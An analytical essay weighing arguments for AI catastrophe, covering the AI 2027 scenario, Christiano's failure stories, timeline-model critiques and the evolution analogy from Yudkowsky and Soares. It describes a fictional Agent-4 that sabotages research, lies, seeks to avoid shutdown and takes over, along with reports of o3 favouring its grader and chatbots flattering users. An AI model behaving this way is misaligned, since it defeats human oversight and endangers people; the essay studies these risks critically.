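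Carlsmith had included a positive version of his argument in an appendix, which gave a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares pointed out that this doesn't help. The positive version lists ways for things to go well, any one of which is enough, so middling probabilities make survival look nearly certain. Six such ways, each with a 50% chance, give a 63/64 chance of survival, or about 98%. Carlsmith replied that he had added the positive version for a different reason, to correct for readers who feel it is virtuous to give any claim a low probability.

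His main objection to Soares's list was that survival doesn't really require everything on it. Humanity might get through with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. Suppose we are sure to survive if all three conditions hold, and have a 30% chance if at least one fails. The total is then

0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3 ≈ 0.46

which is twice what the product suggests. The two lists are not quite symmetrical here. If all six of Carlsmith's premises are true, a catastrophe has happened by definition, so a well-conditioned product can't be higher than the chance of catastrophe. Soares's product puts a limit on the chance of survival only if his conditions are truly necessary, and it isn't obvious that any of them is.

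Lifland made a related complaint in his review, that Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to ask whether some particular system will disempower humanity. He would ask how likely we are to reach a state in which nobody deploys a system that does so, much as good players of a strategy board game think about which positions would let them win. This question makes it harder to overlook the number of developers, though the answer also depends on how alike they are. If 20 developers each have a 95% chance of never deploying such a system, and their chances are independent, the chance that none of them does is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If they all use the same methods, and these either work for everyone or fail for everyone, it is 95%.

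Carlsmith agreed that it matters whether anyone will deploy such a system, and that he could have made this clearer. But he thought that asking about the chance of a good future would bring in too many other issues, such as people misusing aligned AI, mediocre futures, and dangers unrelated to AI.

He doesn't think the way to avoid the multiple-stage fallacy is to stop dividing arguments into stages, since a short list can hide conjunctions. Some claims really are conjunctive, such as a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Estimating the probability of a claim like that should involve separating the parts and multiplying. He thinks the skill is in finding the divisions that an argument really has. When several stages share a common cause, that cause should be a premise itself. In Silver's case,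 that would mean first asking whether Trump was a strong campaigner and then estimating his chances separately for each answer, as in the calculation that gave 19%.

For AI, Carlsmith suggested three things that might connect the stages in this way: a very fast increase in AI capabilities, general incompetence in civilisation's response, and Yudkowsky being right about things in general. Any of these would make several of his later premises more likely together. But he saw little connection between how easy alignment is and how soon powerful AI arrives. He also thought three stages were close to the minimum for this argument, since powerful AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. A reasonable person can doubt each of these for different reasons.

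This seems right, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever draws up the list, and Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about that too. Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive and others disjunctive, but he thought survival belonged with the conjunctive ones. He thought only people who are unusually good at giving extreme conditional probabilities should treat it as disjunctive.

Many people estimate the total risk directly, without stages. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. This estimate avoids the multiple-stage fallacy because it has no stages. But a superforecaster who puts the risk at 1% by 2070 can't tell from Hubinger's estimate whether the two of them disagree about how soon dangerous systems will arrive, how hard those systems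 are to align, or whether people could stop one that had already done a trillion dollars of damage.

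## Detailed scenarios of how a catastrophe could unfold

Scenario writers try to describe how the catastrophe would happen, often month by month, which a single number such as Hubinger's does not show. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (April 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author and a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Vice President JD Vance read the scenario.

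### How people write a scenario

Kokotajlo had already tried the method in August 2021, in a blog post called *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and continued year by year to 2026. *AI 2027* was also written one period at a time. When the team reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take roles such as a government or a company and decide what it would do, and collected comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more fun to read.

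Kokotajlo distinguishes a scenario forecast from speculative fiction by the writer's aim. A novelist can choose an event because it is exciting or makes a point, but a forecaster is supposed to write down whatever seems most likely to happen next, given the story so far. In 2021 his standard was that he knew of no equally detailed story that seemed clearly more plausible to him. *AI 2027* also says that its writers weren't trying to reach any particular ending. Readers can check the dated claims in a scenario, but not the writer's aim.

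Even an honest forecast of this kind is very unlikely to come true in every detail. If a story contains twenty independent details and each is 90% likely, the chance that all of them are right is about 12%. Eli Lifland, another of the authors, accepts this in the AXRP podcast interview *50 – Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Vague statements are more likely to be true, but Lifland thinks specific statements are worth making even when a given one is improbable. Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus think so much detail misleads readers.

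The team claim several benefits for the method. Writing out the whole story made them notice questions they had missed, and sometimes changed how likely a possibility seemed. It also lets other people say exactly where they disagree, and the team offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Anyone can check years later who was right. The team compare the exercise to the US military's war games about Taiwan, which are useful even though nobody expects a war to follow the script.

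The title has caused some confusion about the forecast. When the scenario came out, 2027 was the authors' most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were later. The two can easily differ. Suppose (the numbers are invented) someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over later years. 2027 is the most likely year, but there is a 75% chance that AGI arrives later.

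### The course of events in *AI 2027*

The story follows OpenBrain, an imaginary American company a few months ahead of its rivals. In 2025 it sells AI agents that are impressive but unreliable, and trains a model called Agent-1 to be especially good at AI research. By early 2026 Agent-1 makes the company's research on algorithms 50% faster. China responds in mid-2026 by starting to merge its AI companies into one national project, and in February 2027 its spies steal Agent-2.

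In March 2027 OpenBrain builds Agent-3 and runs 200,000 copies of it, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers sped up thirtyfold. Agent-3 no longer has to reason in English and instead thinks in "neuralese", long lists of numbers that people can't read. By September Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, but it is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and rewarded honesty only where somebody could check. It has ended up wanting to continue its research, gain influence and avoid shutdown, and it secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to the company.

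OpenBrain's safety team notices that Agent-4 seems to be sabotaging its work, but the evidence is circumstantial. In October somebody leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while China is only two months behind.

The story then splits. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4, and Agent-5 wins the government's trust by giving excellent advice. It persuades the military that it needs new weapons to keep up with China, where another misaligned AI system is making the same argument. In 2029 the two systems arrange a peace treaty that replaces them both with a successor they design together. By 2030 robots run most of the economy, and the successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because humans are in the way.

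In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, which has the same starting point, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. The company cuts the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, so they can no longer coordinate their lies. The safety team questions isolated copies, catches them contradicting each other, and shuts Agent-4 down. The team then builds a less capable model that has to reason in English, and uses what it learns from reading that model's thoughts to train another model with the right goals. Humans keep control in this ending, but only a very small group of executives and officials holds it. *AI 2027* recommends neither ending. In a July 2026 essay, the AI Futures Project called for an international deal that would delay superintelligence until 2040.

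Supplementary forecasts on timelines, the speed of takeoff, security and the likely goals of AI systems support the story. The dates in the race ending are:

| Milestone | Date |
|---|---|
| AI does the best human programmer's work in AI research, faster and cheaply | March 2027 |
| AI does the same for every intellectual task in AI research | August 2027 |
| AI is vastly better than the best human AI researcher | November 2027 |
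| AI is much better than the best human at every intellectual task | December 2027 |

The team estimated the time between two milestones by first estimating how long human researchers would take alone, and then how much AI would speed them up. If a step would take humans three years and AI makes research ten times as fast on average, the step takes a little under four months. They thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. The story's nine months between the first and last milestones could therefore shrink to less than two months or stretch to nearly four years.

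### A catastrophe with few dates

*What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, is very different. It describes two ways of losing control, with hardly any dates and no decisive vote.

In the first scenario, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure. It is easier to train a system to persuade somebody than to help them find the truth, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. As companies and governments hand more decisions to such systems, the measurements improve while what people care about slowly gets worse. For a long time people can't tell whether things are going well or badly, and by the time they want to change course, they no longer can.

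In the second scenario, training produces some systems that seek influence, because behaving well is a good way to gain influence while humans are in charge. These systems become part of the economy and the military. Then a war or a natural disaster makes many of them fail at once, and humanity can't recover.

Christiano's account is compatible with many more futures than *AI 2027* is, which makes it more likely to be roughly right but much harder to test. One could test the first part by looking for a growing gap between what institutions measure and how people are actually doing, but Christiano did not say by what year the gap should appear or how large it should be. The two accounts also suggest different precautions, because a few people with good evidence of sabotage could stop the catastrophe in a single meeting in *AI 2027*, but no meeting could stop it in Christiano's first story.

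### What a scenario can establish

If every step in a scenario is possible, and the steps are consistent with each other, then at least one path leads to the outcome. This supports the initial claim that AI could cause a catastrophe, and it answers people who say they can't imagine how AI would take over. But describing a step doesn't make it possible, so someone has to check whether each step could happen.

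The theft of Agent-2 shows how detail gives critics something specific to dispute, which the bare claim that China might steal the model does not. The team suppose that the model takes up about three terabytes and that the thieves copy it in pieces of about 100 gigabytes from some 25 servers. Each server sends just under one gigabyte per second, so each piece takes a couple of minutes. The team think this is slow enough to avoid a major spike in traffic, but the 25 servers would together use about a quarter of the outgoing capacity that the team assume for the whole datacentre. A security engineer could object that somebody would notice. In the story an AI monitor does notice, but too late, so the engineer would have to argue that the company would react within minutes.

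Writing a scenario also exposes steps that an abstract argument leaves out. Dung's argument goes straight from a misaligned system capable of taking over to a takeover. *AI 2027* has to explain why the company keeps using Agent-4 after finding evidence against it, how Agent-5 gets access to the military, and why it waits until 2030 to attack. The explanations involve competition with China, inconclusive tests and politicians who like Agent-5's advice. Each one adds a point where the scenario could be wrong. If the tests had been conclusive, or the Chinese project two years behind, the vote on whether to keep using Agent-4 might have gone the other way.

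### Checking one step: does AI speed up AI research?

Nearly everything in *AI 2027* depends on a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better AI systems that speed it up further. *AI 2027* measures this speedup with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. In the story, the multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 2 with the latest version of Agent-1, 3 with Agent-2 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June and 50 in September.

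The multiplier covers only algorithms. The team assume that better algorithms account for about half of normal AI progress, and that the other half comes from more computing power, which AI doesn't speed up at first. With a multiplier of *m*, overall progress is therefore faster by a factor of

(*m* + 1)/2

A multiplier of 1.5 makes overall progress 1.25 times as fast, 2 makes it 1.5 times as fast, and 3 makes it twice as fast.

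METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, has provided an outside measurement to compare with these figures. It sent a small team to study Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

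Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI and calculate that reality is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The simple formula above would give a smaller lead, at most about three months for an estimate for October 2026, because 1.7 falls between the values for the latest Agent-1 and for Agent-2, which arrives in January 2027 in the scenario. By either calculation, this step is happening at least as early as in the scenario.

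The measurement is much rougher than this comparison suggests. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. If the true figure is 1.1, AI is speeding up research less than it was in the story in early 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. Well-defined tasks may also be easier to improve on than ordinary work.

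The loop also has to continue. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. But in *AI 2027* the multiplier rises from 3 to 50 in about eight months, and a measurement near the beginning of that range doesn't show whether research will run short of computing power or good ideas long before the multiplier reaches 50. Repeating METR's study in mid-2027 would be a much better test.

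### Titotal's criticism of the timelines model

The most detailed criticism of *AI 2027* targeted the model used to forecast its dates. METR measures an AI system's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks it can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and about every four months after that. *AI 2027* extrapolated this trend and estimated the horizon an AI would need to be a superhuman programmer.

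In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), a computational physicist who writes as titotal objected above all to one of the growth curves. The curve is "superexponential", meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the model each doubling takes 10% less time. If the first takes four months, the time needed for *n* doublings is

4 + 4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.9² + … + 4 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

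This is less than 40 months however large *n* is, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon within 40 months, wherever it starts. Going from tasks of one hour to tasks of a working year requires about 11 doublings, which take 27 months on this curve and 44 months if the doubling time stays at four months. Starting from tasks of one minute requires six more doublings, which add two years to the ordinary exponential forecast but only six months to the superexponential one. The superexponential forecast therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve, and much less on how good present systems are.

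Titotal thought that the team had not justified the choice, and that people had made decisions about their lives based on a program of around 300 lines. Others accepted much of this. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, describes a run of the model with the probability of superexponential growth set to about zero because the assumption looked suspicious. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* is more sympathetic to the team and argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit between the model and past data.

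Lifland checked titotal's article for errors before it came out, and the team revised the model in June 2025, which moved its median date back by about a year and a half. Titotal thought most of the objections still applied. The team also found a mistake in a graph it had published and later replaced the graph. Lifland responded more broadly that publishing even a flawed model shows readers where the numbers come from and lets people like titotal find the flaws. He had not fully trusted the model himself, and his own median for the arrival of a superhuman programmer was 2030, compared with the model's December 2028.

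FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the timelines supplement, expected superhuman AI programmers to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

The team have since built a new model and given it other inputs. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses", partly because people disagree so strongly about whether the trend is superexponential. This was close to titotal's main point. They now prefer to extrapolate how much faster AI makes programmers. In the simple version, the speed-up minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's estimates in August 2026 were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 at the point where a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. The number of doublings needed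 is

log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 4.2

which takes about 21 months and gives a date in May 2028. If the present speed-up were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, it would take nearly nine doublings and the date would be in the spring of 2030. The new method has fewer strange properties than the old curve, but it depends on a number that is hard to measure.

The team's forecasts have moved a long way in both directions. Around the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for this milestone was late 2029. By April 2026 it was mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). After METR's report, Lifland, Kokotajlo and the others all forecast that AI systems able to replace human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the new model, the most aggressive one, had given less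 than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the one they now infer. If METR is right, the original scenario was closer to the truth on this point than the more careful model that followed it. That is some evidence for the team's intuitions, but it doesn't justify the superexponential curve, since a poorly supported assumption can produce an accurate forecast by luck.

### How the predictions have turned out

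Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, can be checked against more years of events. He wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and he correctly predicted models that reason step by step in text, heavy use of computing power while a model is answering, American controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* also discusses what he got wrong. For example, he expected AI to match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta had a system playing at a strong human level in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda to have far more influence than it has had.

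*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions from the essay. By its yearly counts, 19 were totally correct, 9 were ambiguous or partly correct, and 7 were wrong. The share that were totally correct fell from 7 out of 9 for 2022 to 5 out of 10 for 2023 and 7 out of 16 for 2024. The grader was an outsider but spent only about an hour on it, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland. The record is still impressive for a forecast made in 2021, but the essay ends in 2026 without a takeover, so its record doesn't show whether Kokotajlo is good at predicting one.

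For *AI 2027* the most thorough grading is by the team themselves. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated for each measurable claim how fast reality was moving compared with the story. They updated this in August. Some of the results are:

| Prediction | Outcome, as the team judged it |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
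| Leading company with annual revenue of $18 billion in late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | Reached in October 2025 |
| Leading American company 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | 0–2 months ahead |
| China begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| Best Chinese models about six months behind | About four months on one index |
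| Leading company secure against top criminal hackers by mid-2026 | Probably not |

The SWE-bench result was the clearest early disappointment. The best score when the team wrote was 72%, so AI systems had made only 2.5 of the 13 points of progress it had predicted. In February, the team judged that quantitative progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In August, it put the pace at 70–90%, though some of that rise may come from dropping the old benchmark predictions from mid-2025. The estimate also depends on the averaging method, since in February averaging over individual predictions gave 75% and averaging over categories gave about 65%.

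They thought the section on early 2026, in which AI automates programming, had held up very well, but the section on China had held up much less well. The Chinese government had apparently not merged its AI companies or made computing power a high priority. Their largest error was in predicting how important the public would consider AI, at least as measured by the survey they had chosen. By November, the most important number in the story was on or ahead of schedule, according to METR's estimate.

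The technical predictions have been more accurate than the political ones. This matters because the race ending depends heavily on politics. Without a centralised Chinese project two months behind, the committee would have less reason to vote for continuing. A closer race among American companies could give it a similar reason, but the team didn't describe that.

Most other forecasters made the opposite mistake and underestimated the speed of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it. This is a reason to give less weight to superforecasters on how soon powerful AI will arrive, but it has less bearing on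 their low estimates for Carlsmith's later premises, such as the one about disempowerment.

### From the early steps to the ending

*AI 2027* has two endings, one in which humans go extinct and one in which they keep control. Both share the same events up to October 2027, so even if all of those events happened exactly as written, they wouldn't favour one ending over the other, and only later events could.

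Success on the early steps can still raise the probability of catastrophe, because it rules out some of the ways the scenario could have failed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reader gave the early steps a 25% chance and thought catastrophe would follow 40% of the time if they happened. Once they happen, that reader's estimate of catastrophe by this route rises from 10% to 40%. Another reader, who also gave the early steps a 25% chance but thought catastrophe would follow only 2% of the time, goes from 0.5% to 2%. Both should be more worried than before, but their estimates still differ by a factor of twenty, and the accurate predictions about revenue and programming haven't narrowed that gap.

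A good record is also some reason to trust the authors' judgement in general. But they made their forecasts for 2025 and 2026 largely by extending trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores, and they warn that the story becomes much less reliable after 2026. They compare the last part to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. They did not derive Agent-4's goals from a trend. They say there is no consensus about what goals such systems would have, and that they chose one hypothesis to make the story concrete.

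*AI 2027* expects companies to find it worthwhile by April 2027 to let models think in neuralese. If the first systems to automate AI research instead do most of their reasoning in honest, readable English, misalignment will be much easier to notice, and *AI 2027* says its story would then be considerably more optimistic.

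## Parables and analogies

The *AI 2027* team picked Agent-4's goals as one hypothesis among several. Yudkowsky and Soares put most of their effort in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* into arguing that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would have goals incompatible with human survival. The book is for the general public and makes much of its case through parables, a comparison with human evolution, and a long story about an AI takeover. MIRI's online supplement to the book answers common questions about each chapter and adds longer discussions.

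### The argument behind the stories

Without the stories, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, so nobody understands in detail why a system behaves as it does.
2. Training a system to succeed at difficult tasks also trains it to pursue goals.
3. These will be strange goals that happened to go with success in training, and not the ones developers intended.
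4. A superintelligence could achieve almost any such goal better without humans, who use resources and might interfere.
5. In a conflict with humanity, it would win.
6. Developers can't learn to prevent this by trial and error, because the first serious failure would kill everyone.
7. Therefore, if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die.

Each story supports a particular part of the argument. In the story for line 5, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine gods who each sponsor a kind of organism and compete to rule the Earth. In a scene quoted by Astral Codex Ten, set two million years ago, the hominid-god announces that the game is nearly won. The scorpion-god points out that hominids have no armour, claws or poison, and the redwood-god can't see where in their bodies they will make the rocket fuel to reach the moon.

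In the parable for line 3, a company called Galvanic trains a chatbot, Mink, to keep users engaged. In the simplest version, Mink becomes superintelligent and keeps people in cages, where they have to chat with it and act delighted. In a version with one small complication, Mink prefers artificial chat partners and kills the real ones. In a version with a larger complication, it prefers strings of nonsense that trigger its sense of engagement more strongly than conversation does. In the last version, it likes its partners angry, for no reason anybody could have guessed.

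*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) reports that the chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on why AI systems would have the wrong goals has about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 about Mink, a hypothetical chatbot, but practically no empirical research. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu also complain that critics have to work out the argument's premises before they can respond to it. They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, so they have an interest in whether AI is judged dangerous.

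### Turning a parable into an argument

One way to work them out is to treat the parable as an argument by analogy. It has a source case, which is the one in the story, and a target case, which is the one we want to know about:

1. The source case has certain features.
2. The target case has them too.
3. In the source case, those features led to a certain result.
4. No difference between the cases would prevent that result in the target case.
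5. Therefore, the target case will probably have the same result.

Some analogies are not arguments. *Analogy bank for AI safety* gives the example of mentioning cigarettes to someone who doubts that a technology could do more harm than good, which only shows that such technologies exist. The informal logicians Trudy Govier and Lowell Ayers doubt that stories give good reasons for what they advocate. Their question is about more ambitious uses of stories, and the answer depends mostly on lines 3 and 4.

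The gods in the parable are imaginary, but hominids did go to the moon, so the story gives some evidence that intelligence can lead to power in ways that an observer looking for claws and poison would miss. It is weaker evidence about a conflict between AI and humanity, because scorpions couldn't understand what hominids were planning, whereas people can monitor an AI system, restrict it and use other AI systems against it.

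An analogy to an entirely imaginary case can't support a prediction. Govier distinguishes inductive analogies, which use a real case to predict what will happen in another, from a priori analogies, which may use an invented case because they are used only to argue that we should treat similar cases alike. Yudkowsky and Soares use an invented case in the supplement to answer the objection that AI might improve slowly. They write that if you tried to enslave unfriendly dragons, how fast the dragons grew up would hardly matter, because the adults would roast you anyway. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer.

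The dragon story is worthless as a prediction for that reason. It does illustrate a smaller point, that slow growth helps only if the owner uses the time to learn something that still works on adult dragons. Whether developers can learn such things about AI is disputed, and the story's ending, in which the dragons roast their owner, assumes an answer without arguing for it.

### What does the gold stand for?

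In another parable, a king orders alchemists to turn lead into gold and threatens to execute anyone who fails, along with their whole village. Many alchemists try anyway. One reader took this to be about the impossibility of building godlike AI, and was surprised to find that Yudkowsky and Soares meant something else:

| In the story | Intended meaning | The reader's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
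| Gold | Aligned superintelligence | Godlike AI |
| The king's punishment | A misaligned AI kills everyone | AI companies go bankrupt |
| Why the alchemists fail | Nobody knows enough yet | The task is impossible |

The plot fits both interpretations, since in each, confident people attempt something beyond their ability and suffer severe consequences when they fail. A reader needs the surrounding chapter to choose between the two. According to MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 11*, that chapter discusses how AI companies approach aligning superintelligence. The reader's interpretation would be an argument for relaxing about AI, while the intended one is an argument for stopping its development.

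The intended meaning fits the history of gold a little better. Physicists have since made tiny amounts of gold from lead in a particle accelerator, so the alchemists' goal was achievable, but not with their methods, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares think about alignment. But we know the alchemists' methods were hopeless because nuclear physics explains why. Nobody has a comparable theory of alignment, so the parable depends on the assumption that current methods are hopeless, which optimists deny.

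Yudkowsky and Soares also say that optimistic AI researchers sound like alchemists proclaiming grand philosophical principles. In *More Was Possible*, a review in Asterisk magazine, Collier objects that real alchemists wrote extremely detailed accounts of their procedures, and that Isaac Newton sounded much the same whether he was writing about alchemy or physics. Collier's more important objection is that the optimists take the problem seriously but have different beliefs about how AI will progress and what it will take to control it.

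### The comparison with evolution

The evolution analogy has a real source case, and the argument for line 3 relies on it more than on any of the parables. In numbered steps:

1. Natural selection favoured organisms by a single standard, which was how well they passed on their genes.
2. Humans ended up wanting other things, such as sweet food, sex, status and friendship, which used to go along with passing on genes.
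3. Once humans were clever enough to invent contraception and junk food, these things came apart from passing on genes, and people mostly followed their wants.
4. Gradient descent also favours whatever scores well by some standard, and developers don't choose the mechanisms inside the system that produce the score.
5. No difference between the two processes would prevent a similar result.
6. Therefore, a superintelligence will probably want things that merely went along with good scores, and will pursue them in ways its developers never intended.

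MIRI's *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* explains why animals evolved urges that helped them reproduce, rather than the goal of reproducing. A squirrel that hid nuts in order to have descendants would have to understand winter, hunger and mating. An urge to hide nuts requires no such understanding, so it evolved first. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, and in experiments they ignored leaks they could see but not hear. MIRI thinks chatbots flatter people for a similar reason. Users rewarded answers that pleased them, and the models acquired something like an urge to flatter, which persists even when a user is losing touch with reality.

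An obvious objection to line 3 is that many people still want children. MIRI's *A lot of people want kids* answers that people care about children and not about genes. Suppose a treatment replaced all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, made the child immune to every illness, and had no side effects. Most parents would eventually accept it, even though this would be a total failure by the standard of natural selection.

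An online poll offers similar evidence. It asked more than 1,500 people whether they would pay $1 for a million children around the world to each be born with one of the respondent's chromosomes, and almost half said no. MIRI's *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was…* equates the offer with having about 21,739 children, dividing a million by the 46 chromosomes in a human cell. But a child gets 23 chromosomes from each parent, so the offer is equivalent to about 43,478 children, which makes the refusals even more striking. MIRI advises against taking the result too seriously because the offer came from "a shady superbeing" and the respondents were mostly Yudkowsky's followers.

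There are also more than eight billion humans, so we have done very well so far by the standard of natural selection. The analogy is good evidence that a trained system won't want exactly what its training rewarded. It is weaker evidence that the difference will be disastrous, because the disaster for our genes is still hypothetical and depends on inventions such as the DNA treatment.

### Is training like evolution?

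Critics mostly attack line 5. The simplest objection is that evolution isn't a person and has no goals for humans to betray. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes this objection but also repairs the argument by comparing evolution to a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. The repaired argument, which still needs line 5, is that humans don't want to minimise evolution's loss function, so AI systems won't want to minimise theirs.

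Bentham's Bulldog, the blogger who put the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6%, describes a more serious difference between evolution and AI training. Nobody guided evolution to make humans behave well in future environments, whereas AI developers choose what to reward and can train a system in many different situations. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the website Lawfare, Kraus (2025) adds that developers, unlike evolution, can pause the process, check how it is going and introduce clever tests, and that they have to make useful products that comply with European law.

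In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms agrees that this is an important difference and finds some hope in it, but doubts that developers will anticipate enough. Harms imagines an uploaded human mind that edits itself until it wants only to earn money as an accountant. Almost nothing in a language model's training concerns such a being, just as nothing in our ancestors' lives concerned condoms. But developers wouldn't have to foresee every invention if a system learned a general concern for people. Most of our grandparents formed sensible opinions about organ transplants, although nobody had prepared them for the question.

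Bentham's Bulldog told Harms that he had something like selective breeding in mind, with intelligent people checking the results. This analogy also draws on a real case, and a more encouraging one, since people who breed dogs for friendliness usually get friendly dogs. The analogy is limited because no breed of dog has become smarter than its breeders. Breeders also select for how a dog behaves, and a superintelligence that knew it was being tested could behave well for that reason alone.

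Barnett and colleagues object on more technical grounds that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains very little information compared with the brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. The human genome would fit into less than a gigabyte, while an adult brain has something like a hundred trillion connections. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly, so they think it is more like human learning than like evolution. In their view, "You do get what you train for," just as a child who grows up in a culture where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

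This weakens line 5 considerably but doesn't remove the problem. Developers can be able to adjust every parameter without knowing which adjustments produce honesty, and the reward still depends on the system's behavior, not its motives. The child also starts with a brain that evolved for living among other people, and even so, children learn what their parents like to hear as well as what their parents believe.

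In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the pessimist defends comparing gradient descent to evolution because evolution is our only example of an outer optimisation process that produced a general intelligence. That is a good reason to study evolution, but with only one example, we can't tell which of its many features produced that intelligence, so we can't tell whether gradient descent shares them.

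### Metaphors in place of arguments?

Bentham's Bulldog complained that the book had "an annoying habit of giving metaphors and parables instead of arguments". He thought the evolution analogy was fine for building intuition but couldn't settle anything until someone addressed the differences, which Yudkowsky and Soares mostly hadn't. Harms replied that they do give simple arguments, then spend many words on intuition because that helps newcomers most, but conceded that the main text doesn't cover the differences exhaustively.

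The supplement makes a simple argument using the example of an AI system trained to paint a barn red. The system might now care about red barns, but it might equally care about moving its arm smoothly, bright colours, or approving looks from you. Any of these would have produced the same behaviour in training, so you can't tell from that behaviour which one the system has. They could lead to very different behaviour once the system is much cleverer. Harms points out that the argument doesn't mention evolution, although Bentham's Bulldog responded to it by listing differences between evolution and training.

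Developers can test the barn argument on existing systems. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of o3 sided more with the grader than with users or developers. In effect, more training had made the system care more about the grader's approval. Results like this are better evidence for line 3 than the squirrel analogy is, although the attempt to replicate the effect in another model failed.

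The argument shows that many goals are consistent with good behaviour, but it doesn't show that the bad ones are likely. Barnett and colleagues answer it with their own analogy, in which a coworker brings home-made cookies to the office. This could be generosity or a plot to poison everyone, but without specific evidence of a plot we assume generosity. Yudkowsky prefers to compare a chatbot to an unseen actress playing a character. An actress who plays a kind nurse may or may not be kind herself. *Against most AI risk analogies* includes this comparison in a list of examples.

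We interpret the same friendly behaviour differently in the two analogies because of what we already know about the people in them. We trust the colleague because long experience has taught us that very few colleagues are poisoners. We draw no conclusions from the actress's friendliness because we know she is paid to act. To choose between the analogies, we would have to know whether training changes an AI system's motives or only its behaviour.

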